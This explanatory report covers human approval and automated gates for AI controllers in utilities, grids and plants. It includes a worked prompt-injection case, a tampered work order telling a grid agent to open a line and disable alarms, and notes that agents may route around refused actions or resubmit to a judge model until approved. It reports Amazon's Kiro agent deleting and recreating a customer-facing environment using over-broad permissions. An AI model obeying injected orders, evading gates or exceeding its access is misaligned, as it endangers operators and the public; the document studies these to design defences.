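Operators also need enough attention for each warning. *Identifying NPP operator stressors using grounded theory*, a study of nuclear control rooms, reports that frequent and false alarms make it harder to recognise critical ones. Operators have to work out whether each alarm is valid and urgent, which adds to their workload and stress.

Intensive-care wards have had this problem for years. In *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, researchers asked 14 staff on a heart and chest ward about adding AI predictions, and all 14 brought up alarm fatigue. One estimated that about 85% of alarms were false, but said that staff were ethically obliged to check every one. The monitors at the 40 tanks would do worse, with about 95% of their alarms false.

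Many control room operators have little attention to spare. *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention* reports that around 45% of employees in Germany's energy supply sector say stress has increased over the past two years. To its authors' knowledge, there is no standard method for evaluating the assistance systems that grid dispatchers use. A utility that adds an AI assistant to reduce workload may therefore have no good way to tell whether it does.

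### The queue for approval

The tank monitors raise 241 alarms a day, or about 10 an hour. If each alarm needs a person's approval and one operator takes 4 minutes on average to handle one, the operator is busy two-thirds of the time, which looks comfortable.

But the requests do not arrive at even intervals. The simplest queueing model assumes that they arrive at random and that the time to handle each one varies widely around the average. The mean time from a request's arrival to its clearance is then

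60 minutes / (15 − 10) = 12 minutes

An answer takes 12 minutes on average, of which 8 are spent waiting and 4 in review. The pump's cycle lasts 5 minutes, so about two-thirds of answers come too late for the decision they concern. Even if every review took exactly 4 minutes, the average total would still be 8 minutes.

If a storm doubles the requests from 10 to 20 an hour and the operator can handle only 15, the backlog grows by 5 an hour. After six hours, about 30 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait two hours. When the storm ends, the backlog shrinks by only 5 an hour, so the operator needs another six hours to catch up.

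| Situation | Requests per hour | Operators | Mean time to clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 10 | 1 | 12 minutes |
| Ordinary day | 10 | 2 | 4.5 minutes |
| Storm | 20 | 1 | Keeps growing |
| Storm | 20 | 2 | 7.2 minutes |
| Ordinary day, a tenth of the false alarms | 1.4 | 1 | 4.4 minutes |
| Storm, a tenth of the false alarms | 2.8 | 1 | 4.9 minutes |

Reducing the false alarms helps more than hiring a second operator and adds no wages. It also keeps the average time per request just below 5 minutes in the storm, though many requests would still take longer.

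The utility has to decide what happens to a request that nobody answers in time. If it is approved by default, an overloaded control room will let requests through without reviewing them. Refusing it by default lets the float switch take over, which prevents an overflow but gives up the AI's savings. The request should also expire, because an operator who approves it after 12 minutes is approving a speed that the AI chose for a different water level.

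The model's estimates for storms are optimistic because it treats the requests as independent, when a real storm can disturb many sites within minutes of each other. Instead of answering 40 requests separately, an operator would then do better to make one decision for all 40 sites, such as putting every pump on its float switch until the weather clears.

### Robotaxis in a power cut

A queue of this kind formed in San Francisco on Saturday, 20 December 2025. A power cut affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went out at major junctions, and several Waymo driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

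Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before they cross, according to the company's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests arrived in a "concentrated spike". The resulting backlog delayed some of the answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dark signals. It eventually paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

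Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and says they worked well in smaller outages. Each request was sensible by itself, but a single power cut prompted requests from cars all over the city, just as a storm would at the tank sites. Stopping to wait, normally the safe response, became unsafe for the traffic behind.

Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing a jam could require moving particular cars first. Remote helpers who treat each car as a separate case may find this difficult. An operator who approves pump speeds one tank at a time could similarly overlook how tanks on a shared water main affect each other.

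Waymo's remedy is to give the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks. Whether the change is worthwhile depends mainly on how often the person refused to confirm. If refusals were very rare, the checks added delay and little safety. Waymo's account does not include the number of refusals, the number of requests or the length of the delays.

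### Slow takeover and lost skill

Supervision has a different weakness, because the operator may have to take over without having followed what the AI was doing. An older meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation reduced workload and improved routine performance, but made people worse at taking over when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls.

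Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues tested the effect with 204 students in a simulated air traffic control room (*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, 2025). Half the students had software that resolved conflicts between aircraft automatically. The other half had software that only highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and these students had to decide whether to act. Over three half-hour sessions, both versions handled 24 of 30 conflicts and missed the same six.

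The students with the more automated version took longer to resolve the conflicts it had missed. A 12-second delay would hardly matter at a water tank, but in that time an aircraft at 510 knots, a speed the simulation used, flies 1.7 nautical miles, about a third of the 5-mile minimum separation.

Students in both groups resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when they reported a higher workload or more fatigue than usual. The results for trust were harder to interpret, because students were better at catching the software's failures when they trusted it more than usual, but in the team's previous experiment higher trust had made participants slower. A system that lowers the level of automation when its operator is tired may therefore be more promising than one based on measuring trust.

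Real controllers have far more training than these students, but the software failed in one conflict out of five, so the students had good reason to stay alert. People who supervise a system that fails once a year may be even slower.

They may also have forgotten what to do. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation takes away the routine work through which operators keep their skills, but leaves them to handle the hardest cases. Gaube and colleagues see the same danger with AI, which reduces both practice and the feedback people learn from. The newest evidence they cite comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies, so it is less certain how quickly control-room staff lose their skills.

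If a tank needs a manual takeover twice a year and five teams share the shifts, each team gets to practice one about every two and a half years. Drilling each team every three months would give it ten times as much practice as real takeovers do. A utility could also switch off the AI for one shift a month, which would test the manual equipment as well as the people.

### Running the plant by hand

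When the AI is unavailable, operators should not normally have to work by hand, because a float switch or other conventional automation can take over. But a cyberattack or network failure can disable the AI and the central control system together. The SANS Institute, which sells cybersecurity training, asked 696 industrial security practitioners whether their critical processes could then run safely in manual mode for more than 48 hours. Of these, 15% said they were fully capable of it, 34% said partially and 40% did not know (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*).

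Senior executives were more confident in a separate SANS survey. All of them expected production to continue if an attacker fully compromised their office IT, with 38% expecting it to continue indefinitely on isolated control systems and 62% for a time under manual control. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, cautions that the two surveys used different questions and that SANS does not say how many executives answered. Seven technology vendors sponsored the survey, and several of them sell tools that monitor industrial networks.

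The 40% who did not know may be the most useful result, because they could find out by running a drill. Only 29% of organisations test their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16% have never formally tested them. Plant managers and frontline operators, who would have to run the process, are required participants in 58% of exercises. Knowledge is also concentrated in a few people. 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key employees would delay the response to an incident or put it at severe risk.

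In its 2023 survey, SANS found that 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for running in a reduced or manual mode. Such a plan is much easier to achieve than two days of safe production by hand, so this figure does not prove that manual capability has declined since.

Staffing often limits manual control. One control-room operator can supervise a utility's 40 tanks while the automation works. If one crew can look after four neighbouring tanks by hand and works a 12-hour shift, the utility needs 10 crews at a time and 20 a day. Few utilities would employ that many people just in case. A more realistic plan would rank the sites, send crews to those that supply hospitals or have no float switch, and leave the others on local automation.

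### Is approval mostly a formality?

Critics argue that human oversight often protects the organisation more than the public. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that it can create an "illusion of control" and scapegoat someone who had the responsibility but not the power to prevent harm. A law that requires human oversight does not solve this, since a utility can comply on paper by recording a name next to each decision.

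The criticism is persuasive for frequent, routine approvals. An operator who receives 10 requests an hour, almost all of them false alarms, has little reason to study each one, and the operator's answer would often come too late. The criticism is much less persuasive for air traffic control, where trained people know their tools' faults and can override them immediately. Approval is most likely to be useful when requests are rare, the consequences are serious and the operator has time to investigate.

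The time operators spend on each request is a better indicator of whether they are checking the tank AI's proposals than their approval rate. An operator who approves 99.9% of proposals may not be checking them, or may be correctly judging an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. But if a proper check takes 4 minutes and the typical approval takes 3 seconds, most approvals are made without a proper check.

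The most direct test of human approval is to add known bad proposals to the operator's queue and set the gate to discard any that the operator approves. If the operator catches 42 out of 60, the true catch rate is probably between 60% and 80%. The test proposals have to be rare and look ordinary, because operators who expect them will pay more attention than usual and the measured rate will be too high.

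The measured rate can then replace the 70% in the cost test. If operators catch only half of the bad decisions, a $20 review is worth its cost when the probability of harm is above 1 in 5,000, compared with 1 in 7,000 at the 70% rate. If they catch almost none, the review adds expense and delay but prevents almost no harm.

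## How are language-model agents gated?

The requests of a language-model agent are much harder to check than a pump speed, which is a single number that an operator or a gate can compare with the level in the tank. A language-model agent is a large language model connected to software tools, such as a database search, a grid simulator or a switching system. It reads a task in plain language, then calls tools and reads their results until it has an answer or has made a change.

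*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) points out that nobody can determine beforehand which tools an agent will call or in what order. Much of an agent's usefulness comes from this flexibility, because it can try another approach when it meets an error. But when a gate refuses an action, the agent may treat the refusal as an error too and look for another way to carry out the action.

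Identical prompts can also produce different actions, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with CISA and four other cyber agencies. One successful test therefore doesn't show that an agent will get the task right next time.

The data an agent reads can contain instructions too. A faulty sensor can give the tank's AI a wrong level but not a new task. An agent reads work orders, emails and manuals as text, and its own instructions are also text, so it may follow a sentence that an attacker has placed in a document. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

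### Why a safe set is hard to define

The tank's safe set is a range of water levels. For an agent with broad access to a utility's computers, the safe set would have to cover every file, account and setting, and it would also depend on why the agent was acting. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs security patches and can write to any file. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The command to delete old logs looks the same whether the purpose is routine housekeeping or destroying evidence.

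Designers can get around this by restricting the agent until a safe set exists. Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, allows only four commands on a simulated power grid: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect some customers' load, or do nothing. The gate applies this rule:

release = (the command is well formed) and (the predicted grid state is in *S*)

*S* contains the states in which the network stays connected, every line and generator stays within its limits, and the disconnected load does not exceed a set amount. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) further restricts its model to proposing which lines to open during a wildfire shutoff, in a fixed format that other software can check.

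Rafy's *S* gives less protection than the tank's safe set because it covers only the state immediately after the command, not whether a backup could keep the grid safe afterward. A grid can satisfy every condition in *S* even when a single fault would cause a blackout.

### Early designs that checked but did not block

In November 2024, the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) published an early design for grid control rooms called eGridGPT. It is a generative-AI assistant that works with a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* and call for rigorous testing, validation and human oversight. But the design has no gate in the strict sense, according to Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*. The twin validates the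 model's outputs but doesn't block bad ones, and a person reviews them but doesn't have to approve each action before it runs.

Later systems added more checks. *GridMind* (2025) has its agents call conventional grid solvers, then verifies that each calculation converged and that the power balances. These checks catch failed calculations, but a correct calculation can still describe an unsafe action. In *Grid-Agent* (2025), one agent plans a remedy, another tries it on a copy of the network, and a third reruns the analysis to see whether the plan caused new problems. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial that compares such systems, rates this verification as partial.

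### One switching request, step by step

Suppose three identical lines feed a town, and each can carry 100 MW. The town is using 240 MW, so each line carries 80 MW. The grid operator's agent finds an attacker's work order with instructions to open Line 2, supposedly to clear a diagnostic code, and to switch off the line's alarms. Rafy uses a similar tampered work order to show why a correctly formed command can still be dangerous.

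The first control is narrow permissions. The agent can read alarms, work orders and measurements and run simulations, but has no credentials for the breakers. Read-only access is a sensible default because it limits a misled agent to bad proposals. The assistant that Mylonas and colleagues built for a model of the Greek transmission grid has nine tools, and the three with side effects need approval. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends checking permissions at every call, because an attacker can exploit a permission checked only at start-up. It also advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out letting an agent operate a breaker directly.

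The agent's proposal then reaches a gateway, a program that every tool call must pass through. Errico and colleagues, who work for technology vendors, recommend a gateway because the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, does not enforce permissions. The gateway checks that the tool is on an approved list, that Line 2 exists and that the agent has not exceeded its step budget, which is five steps by default in the Greek system. Like the all-must-pass gates described earlier, it refuses any call that fails one check. Switching off alarms is not on the list, so the gateway refuses that part of the proposal. The command to open Line 2 is well formed and passes.

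Next, a power-flow check simulates how electricity would redistribute after the switch. With Line 2 open, the other two lines would carry 120 MW each, so the gate rejects the request and reports the overload as the reason. The agent may then propose the same switch for a time when demand is lower, as it should if the job is genuine. The new proposal could still fail, depending on the demand at that time and how strict the check is. Grid operators commonly apply the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any one further component.

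| Town's demand | Load on each line now | Load on each remaining line with Line 2 open | Load on the last line if another fails | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 MW | 80 MW | 120 MW | 240 MW | Fails immediately |
| 150 MW | 50 MW | 75 MW | 150 MW | Passes the simple check but fails N-1 |
| 90 MW | 30 MW | 45 MW | 90 MW | Passes both |

At 3 a.m., with demand at 90 MW, the request passes both checks and goes to the human operator. In joint guidance quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, cyber agencies recommend human approval "where the cost of error is high". In the Greek system, approval is a single-use token tied to the user, session, tool and exact arguments, so approval to open Line 2 can't be used to open Line 3. The token expires after five minutes by default. If the operator takes longer, the agent has to resubmit the request, and the gate can then simulate the grid's current state.

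The operator calls the maintenance team, learns that nobody ordered the job and refuses the request. A power-flow check could not have caught this, because opening the line at 3 a.m. is physically safe. Rafy acknowledges that such a check cannot determine whether an action's purpose is legitimate. An operator with enough time and a reason to call can find out, but human review has the same limits here as it does for pump speeds.

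Finally, investigators need to find out where the request came from. The agent should have its own identity and keys, because its actions would otherwise be logged under the account of the engineer it was working through. The log records the work order, both proposals, the reasons for each refusal and the operator's decision. The Australian Signals Directorate advises against giving agents write access to logs. Rafy's log also stores a digital fingerprint of each record in the next one, so if anybody alters an old record, it no longer matches its stored fingerprint.

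### What the experiments found

Mylonas and colleagues tested their controls on 118 tasks, including 14 adversarial ones, with four fairly small language models. In 1,416 runs, no model ran an unlisted tool, exceeded its step budget or took an unapproved action with side effects. The checks added 12 to 16 milliseconds per request.

The software enforces these rules whatever the model proposes, so a perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. With the controls removed, the same model carried out, without approval, all 45 actions that required it, which is a more useful result. These actions were only simulations and forecasts, since the system cannot switch real equipment. The rules also do not ensure that a proposal is correct. In 3 of 60 ordinary approval runs, the model proposed analysing one line when the user had asked for two, and the gate held the proposal for approval as it would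 have held a correct one.

The controls also protect the information the operator relies on. The model may refer to a simulation result only by a label, and the software fills in the number. Without the control layer, the underlying data fully supported the numbers in only 39% of the answers. An operator who reads that Line 1 will carry 45 MW when the simulation gave 120 MW could unknowingly approve an overload.

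Rafy tested the power-flow gate on a standard 14-node grid model. The proposals came from a random generator set to choose an unsafe action 84% of the time, so the test measures how well the gate works, not how easily language models make unsafe proposals. Of 500 proposals under attack, 421 were unsafe. Checking only their format stopped none of them, and a filter that looked for suspicious wording stopped half. The power-flow gate stopped them all and blocked no safe proposals, but it used the same grid model that had labelled the proposals safe or unsafe. When the lines' true ratings were 20% below those in the model, it accepted 30% of the unsafe actions. If the town's lines could actually carry only 80 MW, they would fail the N-1 rule at 3 a.m., but the check would still pass them.

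Xia tested the independent-meter gate described earlier with real language-model agents. Three Claude models handled the same kind of solar export requests, some of which would have broken the voltage limit. Even with no gate, the agents consulted the independent meters in 89% to 100% of runs. When an attacker had falsified the main data, none of 174 unsafe requests led to a violation. A misleading note in the data led to violations in 3 of 87 cases, and errors in the utility's own records led to violations in 5 of 69. The gate would have prevented seven of the eight violations.

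| Test | Checker | Unsafe actions stopped | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafy, accurate grid model | Text filter | 211 of 421 | None |
| Rafy, accurate grid model | Power-flow check | 421 of 421 | None |
| Rafy, true line ratings 20% lower | Power-flow check | About 70% | None |
| Xia, decisions by Claude agents | Power-flow check with independent meters | 7 of 8 | At most 4 percentage points of the safe export requested |

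The agents' caution reduced the allowed export far more than the gate did. On safe requests with accurate data, the agents allowed 68% to 76% of the export requested. A simple script that treated its data as accurate, combined with the gate, allowed 96%, though a few unsafe requests still got through under attack. A utility that wants the full benefit of its solar power might therefore do better with a less cautious proposer and a good gate than with a cautious agent alone.

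Xia also tested whether the gate has to be compulsory. When two of the models could call it as an optional tool, one did so in 93% of runs and the other in all of them. Making the gate compulsory did not reduce these models' violations, because almost all of those that remained came from requests the gate had wrongly approved. But a script that never called the gate caused 72 violations when the check was optional and none when it was compulsory. Compulsory checking therefore protects against an agent that skips the gate, and a utility may not know it has such an agent until after a model update or a misleading document. Xia tested one family of models on one simulated network, so the rates may not apply elsewhere.

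Changing an agent's prompt or tools can make earlier test results unreliable. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) presents Stormbreaker, a testbed for agents in power systems and operational technology. Users can change one component at a time, such as the instructions or the tools, and measure the effect. They can also make a scenario steadily harder until the agent fails. A utility could repeat both kinds of test whenever it changes an agent's configuration.

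### The interruption at Amazon Web Services

An incident at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 shows what can happen when an agent inherits a person's access. According to a Financial Times report summarised by The Standard, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system that customers used. The agent reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed.

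Amazon disputes that AI was the cause. It blames a misconfigured role (a set of access rights) and says that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same problem. It says the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" (*Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*). Employees told the newspaper that AI tools had the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineer had not needed a second person's approval. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. The newspaper also reported a second incident, but Amazon calls the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false".

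The two accounts disagree more about blame than about how the interruption happened. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same system. However, an engineer would probably hesitate before deleting something customers were using, and an organisation may have been relying on that hesitation without realising it. This is why an agent needs narrower permissions than its user. Peer review also involves a second person, while an authorisation prompt goes only to the person who gave the agent the task.

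Read-only access still leaves some risk, because a person may act on an agent's bad advice. After outages on Amazon's shopping site in early 2026, the company said that one involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an agent had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki", Retail Gazette reports. A gateway for the agent's tool calls would not have prevented this, because a person made the change. In an internal note, Amazon promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site, according to Fortune (2026). On a power grid, the equivalent would be to run the power-flow check on every switching request, whether it comes from an agent or a person.

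### Fixed rules or a second model as judge

A second language model might detect that a work order makes no sense, which a power-flow check can't do. It could compare the proposed action with the task and flag, for example, that installing a patch doesn't require deleting firewall logs. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends having a second agent check new tasks against policy before execution. It suggests requiring approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate, plus a person when they are high.

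Fixed rules give the same answer every time, take milliseconds and are easy to audit. How well they work depends mostly on what they examine. Rafy's text filter and power-flow check both use fixed rules, but the first checks the wording of an instruction and the second checks its consequences. Fixed rules fail when nobody has anticipated the problem, which is likely when an agent has many tools.

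If a judge's answers vary between runs, an agent can get a bad request approved by resubmitting it, which would not work against a fixed rule. Suppose the judge wrongly approves a particular bad request 5% of the time. If its answers are independent, the chance of at least one approval in five attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The gateway should therefore record refusals and send any repeat of a refused request to a person instead of back to the judge.

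Judging models can also be misled, and a judge, like any monitor, needs data that the agent does not share.

Giving a model the rules in its prompt does not make it equivalent to a rule-based gate either. Xia simplified the gate's rules to fit in the agents' prompts. A script that applied the simplified rules exactly still let through 6 of 23 unsafe requests when the utility's records were wrong, because those rules were cruder than the gate's statistical tests.

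A judge is probably best used as an extra safeguard on top of fixed rules. It could refuse a request or send it to a person, but it could not approve anything that a fixed rule had refused, or replace a person's approval where the rules require one. Even if the judge were misled, the utility would still have the protection of its fixed rules.

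## What have gated systems done in real operations?

Most of the evidence on gates comes from simulators and testbeds. Few organisations have let a learned controller run working equipment for months and then published the results. The best accounts concern cooling plants and a distillation column at a chemical works. Electricity control rooms have mostly limited AI to giving advice. A well-documented failure in finance in 2012 involved no AI, but it happened because nothing stopped a faulty program's orders before they reached the market.

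### Cooling Google's data centres

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre operators. The operators learned from it but found that carrying out its advice took too much effort and supervision, so the companies let the AI set the equipment itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that every five minutes, the AI read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose the most efficient settings that met its safety limits.

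Several checks came between the AI and the equipment. The AI, which ran in the cloud, discarded any action in which it had low confidence and checked the rest against limits the operators had set. It then sent its chosen action to the data centre, where the local control system checked the action against its own limits. If the AI still broke a safety limit, the plant automatically switched to a neutral state. Operators could also leave AI mode at any time, and the site's conventional rules would take over without a sudden change in settings.

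The improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. However, Gamble and Gao compared the plant with its own past, so changes in weather or equipment could explain part of the gain. They don't report how often the local system rejected an action or how often operators took over. They say they kept the AI to a narrow range of settings, which reduced the savings, and planned to widen the range later.

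These results are for 2018 and don't show how Google cools its data centres today. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns from rewards for its actions, because no public primary source establishes that it was one. The gate works the same way whether or not the system used reinforcement learning.

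### A stricter test in two buildings

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a related system on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. It controlled the chiller plant, which makes the cold water for air conditioning. Every five minutes, a decision went through these steps:

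1. The AI generated up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, all of which satisfied 59 fixed limits on its actions.
2. A group of neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination and its effect on 24 measurements that the building managers wanted to keep within bounds.
3. The AI discarded any combination that might break one of those bounds, with an allowance for disagreement between the networks.
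4. It usually chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, but occasionally tried a less certain one in order to learn.
5. The building management system checked the chosen action and could change it before passing it to the equipment.

The allowance in step 3 is a safety margin that grows with uncertainty. Suppose the water must stay at or below 7.0°C. If the networks predict 6.8°C on average with a standard deviation of 0.3°C, adding one standard deviation gives 7.1°C, and the AI discards the action. If the standard deviation were 0.1°C, the total would be 6.9°C and the action would pass.

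The design could guarantee only the 59 limits on actions. Keeping the 24 measurements within bounds depended on the predictions. In practice, the AI kept them there about as often as the conventional controller did. Neither always succeeded, partly because some bounds were too tight.

The researchers alternated the AI and the conventional controller daily for three months at each site. They ignored the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The AI used 13% less energy in the mixed-use building and 9% less on the campus. These savings are smaller than Google's 30%, but the evidence for them is much stronger. Engineers had also tuned the conventional controller before the trial, which made it harder to outperform. The AI saved less in hot weather and under heavy loads, when the chillers were close to full capacity and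 it had fewer options.

In some cycles the limits contradicted each other, leaving the AI with no permitted action. At the water tank, this would happen if one rule required a minimum pump speed while another forbade the rise in level that speed would cause. Luo and colleagues also found that the conventional controller did things the AI's limits prohibited. They relaxed those limits together with Trane, the company that managed the building systems. The plant had already been operating in the forbidden range under its old controller, which makes this less worrying than most cases of loosening a gate because it gets in the way.

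Part of the problem was that nobody had written the limits down. The building managers could recognise an unacceptable situation when they saw one, but they had never had to list them all in advance. A utility that installs a gate on an old plant should expect to have to write such a list.

The trial also exposed a fault that an accuracy check would have missed. The conventional controller had rarely varied its settings, so the AI's early models learned to predict energy use from the weather and the load alone. They predicted past data well but were useless for choosing between settings. The researchers found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. They eventually trained the models only on data from the days when the AI was in control, although they had about ten times as much from the conventional controller.

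Some faulty sensor data was discovered only after a fallback had taken control of the plant from the AI. The fallback worked as it should, but the AI's own data checks had missed the problem.

As the 2026 survey points out, this evidence comes from two field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout.

### A distillation column in Japan

The longest published record comes from a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, that makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The chemical company JSR owned the plant until April 2022, and ENEOS Materials owns it now. The plant's partner was Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems.

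Operators at one distillation column used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. They had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible to reduce the column's need for steam. Conventional automation could not do both. The company deliberately chose a task like this for reinforcement learning and left alone the controls that already worked well.

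The AI took over in stages. It first trained on a simulator of the plant. Engineers then compared its behaviour with past and live data, and sent it back for more training if they could not explain what it did. For the next six months, it only made recommendations, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the control system. If it made a recommendation every 15 minutes, they had about 17,500 to judge. After those six months, it controlled the valves directly.

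Fixed rules limited the AI's commands. The plant's alarms, emergency shutdown system, and interlocks stayed active. Interlocks block an operation unless certain conditions are met. Operators could stop the AI at any time. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," said Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. According to Yokogawa (2022), the companies had also planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned.

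In the first test, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, the AI ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover or substandard product. The test then continued for most of a year, during which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the AI used 40% less steam than manual control to maintain the liquid level. This figure does not cover steam use across the whole plant. Sakura told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that the AI had been in routine use for more than four years with no problems caused by the model.

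The absence of manual takeovers is less informative than it sounds, because it depends partly on how free operators feel to interrupt the AI. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls during the 35 days from operators asking whether they could stop the AI. It was moving the valves in ways they had never considered. The AI may well have been right each time, but the operators evidently felt that they needed permission to stop it.

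The fallback also has a weakness that the companies do not discuss. When an operator stops the AI, the column returns to normal operation, which for these two valves means manual control. Operators now get much less practice at manual control than when they adjusted the valves every 15 minutes. The plant's interlocks and shutdown system would still prevent an accident, but product quality might suffer.

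Yokogawa's accounts are also hard to reconcile on whether the original model stayed in use after a maintenance shutdown. In 2023 it wrote that the same model could still be used after the plant was modified during a shutdown, citing this as evidence of robustness. It later wrote that a new, more stable version went into use in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns. If they refer to the same one, the trial usefully shows that the partners could update the model successfully, but it gives less evidence of how the original would cope with a changed plant.

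This evidence concerns a single column, and nearly all of it comes from the seller and a satisfied customer. Yokogawa also sponsored Control Global's coverage. None of these accounts reports how many times the fixed rules limited the AI.

Yokogawa has since moved to larger processes. *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (Gas Processing News, October 2025) reported that several coordinated AI controllers were running at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. They control a process that uses a chemical called amine to remove acid gases from natural gas. As in Japan, Yokogawa trained the AI on a simulator, connected it to a control system with existing safety functions, and extended its control in phases. In early results, amine and steam use fell by 10–15% and electricity use by about 5%, with a detailed evaluation still under way. Because the controllers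 act on connected equipment, gates that are safe individually could be unsafe in combination, so the evaluation should be more informative than another year of results from the two valves.

On 19 November 2026, Yokogawa began selling a version of CENTUM, its main control system, with AI functions as standard (Yokogawa, 2026). Future buyers may not have the research team and 18 months of preparation that the partners in Yokkaichi had, but they will still have to write the AI's limits and train the operators themselves.

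### Why grid control rooms keep AI as an adviser

Power grids already rely on automation that acts without approval. Protective relays disconnect faulty lines in a fraction of a second, and the dispatch software at ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, sends new output targets to power stations about every five minutes. Control room operators are therefore used to automatic decisions, but they are more cautious about learned models.

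In August 2025, ERCOT described two current uses of machine learning. One set of tools forecasts how much energy the grid's batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will use. Another tool, still in development, looks for unusual market prices. Most pricing errors come from faulty data fed into the dispatch software, and some could go unnoticed for more than six months under the existing rule-based checks. The new tool would use AI to monitor conventional automation, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement.

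Recommendations during emergencies, such as which customers to disconnect, were only a potential use. ERCOT says adoption is slow partly because a model's output is hard to explain to the engineers who have to trust it. ERCOT's data are also scattered and incomplete, and few of its staff have machine-learning experience.

Regulation is another reason for caution. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets mandatory standards for the grid, requires certified people to run it in real time. An AI could advise those people without changing that arrangement, but one that replaced their judgement would be much harder to fit in. ERCOT also notes that NERC's cybersecurity standards may need new definitions before grid operators can run critical systems in the cloud, where much machine learning takes place.

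PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia, came close to using AI for one of the most serious decisions a grid operator makes, cutting off customers' power. In 2022, a severe windstorm knocked out 16 transmission lines or other pieces of equipment in the area of the utility American Electric Power. PJM ordered the utility to cut off some customers to keep overloads from causing a wider blackout. PJM's tools were designed to handle one failure and one overloaded element at a time, but this emergency involved many.

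PJM staff later developed a method that calculates how much demand to cut to relieve several overloads at once. A machine-learning algorithm then suggests which local lines to disconnect. The tests succeeded, but Walter, Cabezas and colleagues (2024) report in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* that an operator would still have to verify the plan before PJM sent it to a utility. A plan that deals with 16 outages at once may be too complicated to verify by eye, so the operator would need a separate power-flow calculation.

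Other PJM projects failed for more ordinary reasons. A model that forecast power exchanges with neighbouring grids performed very well in places, but PJM dropped it because nobody had time to maintain it. A tool that detected unusual patterns in electricity demand could show a storm crossing the region, but it gave operators nothing to act on. PJM also tried to automate the identification of maintenance tickets that involved switching on new equipment, but left the task to people because each company's tickets needed different text processing.

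These projects all failed before anyone had to consider a gate, and none failed because an AI gave a dangerous command. This suggests that problems with maintenance and usefulness limit AI in control rooms at least as much as safety does.

The boundary has moved a little in 2026, for example with the basic actions that EPRI's alarm assistant now suggests.

### Knight Capital: 45 minutes without a gate

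Knight Capital, the firm in Srivastava and Sah's main example, was one of the largest traders of US shares. On 1 August 2012, its automated order router made unwanted trades for about 45 minutes. The firm first put its loss at $440 million, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later put it at more than $460 million. The program contained no AI and exactly followed instructions that were wrong.

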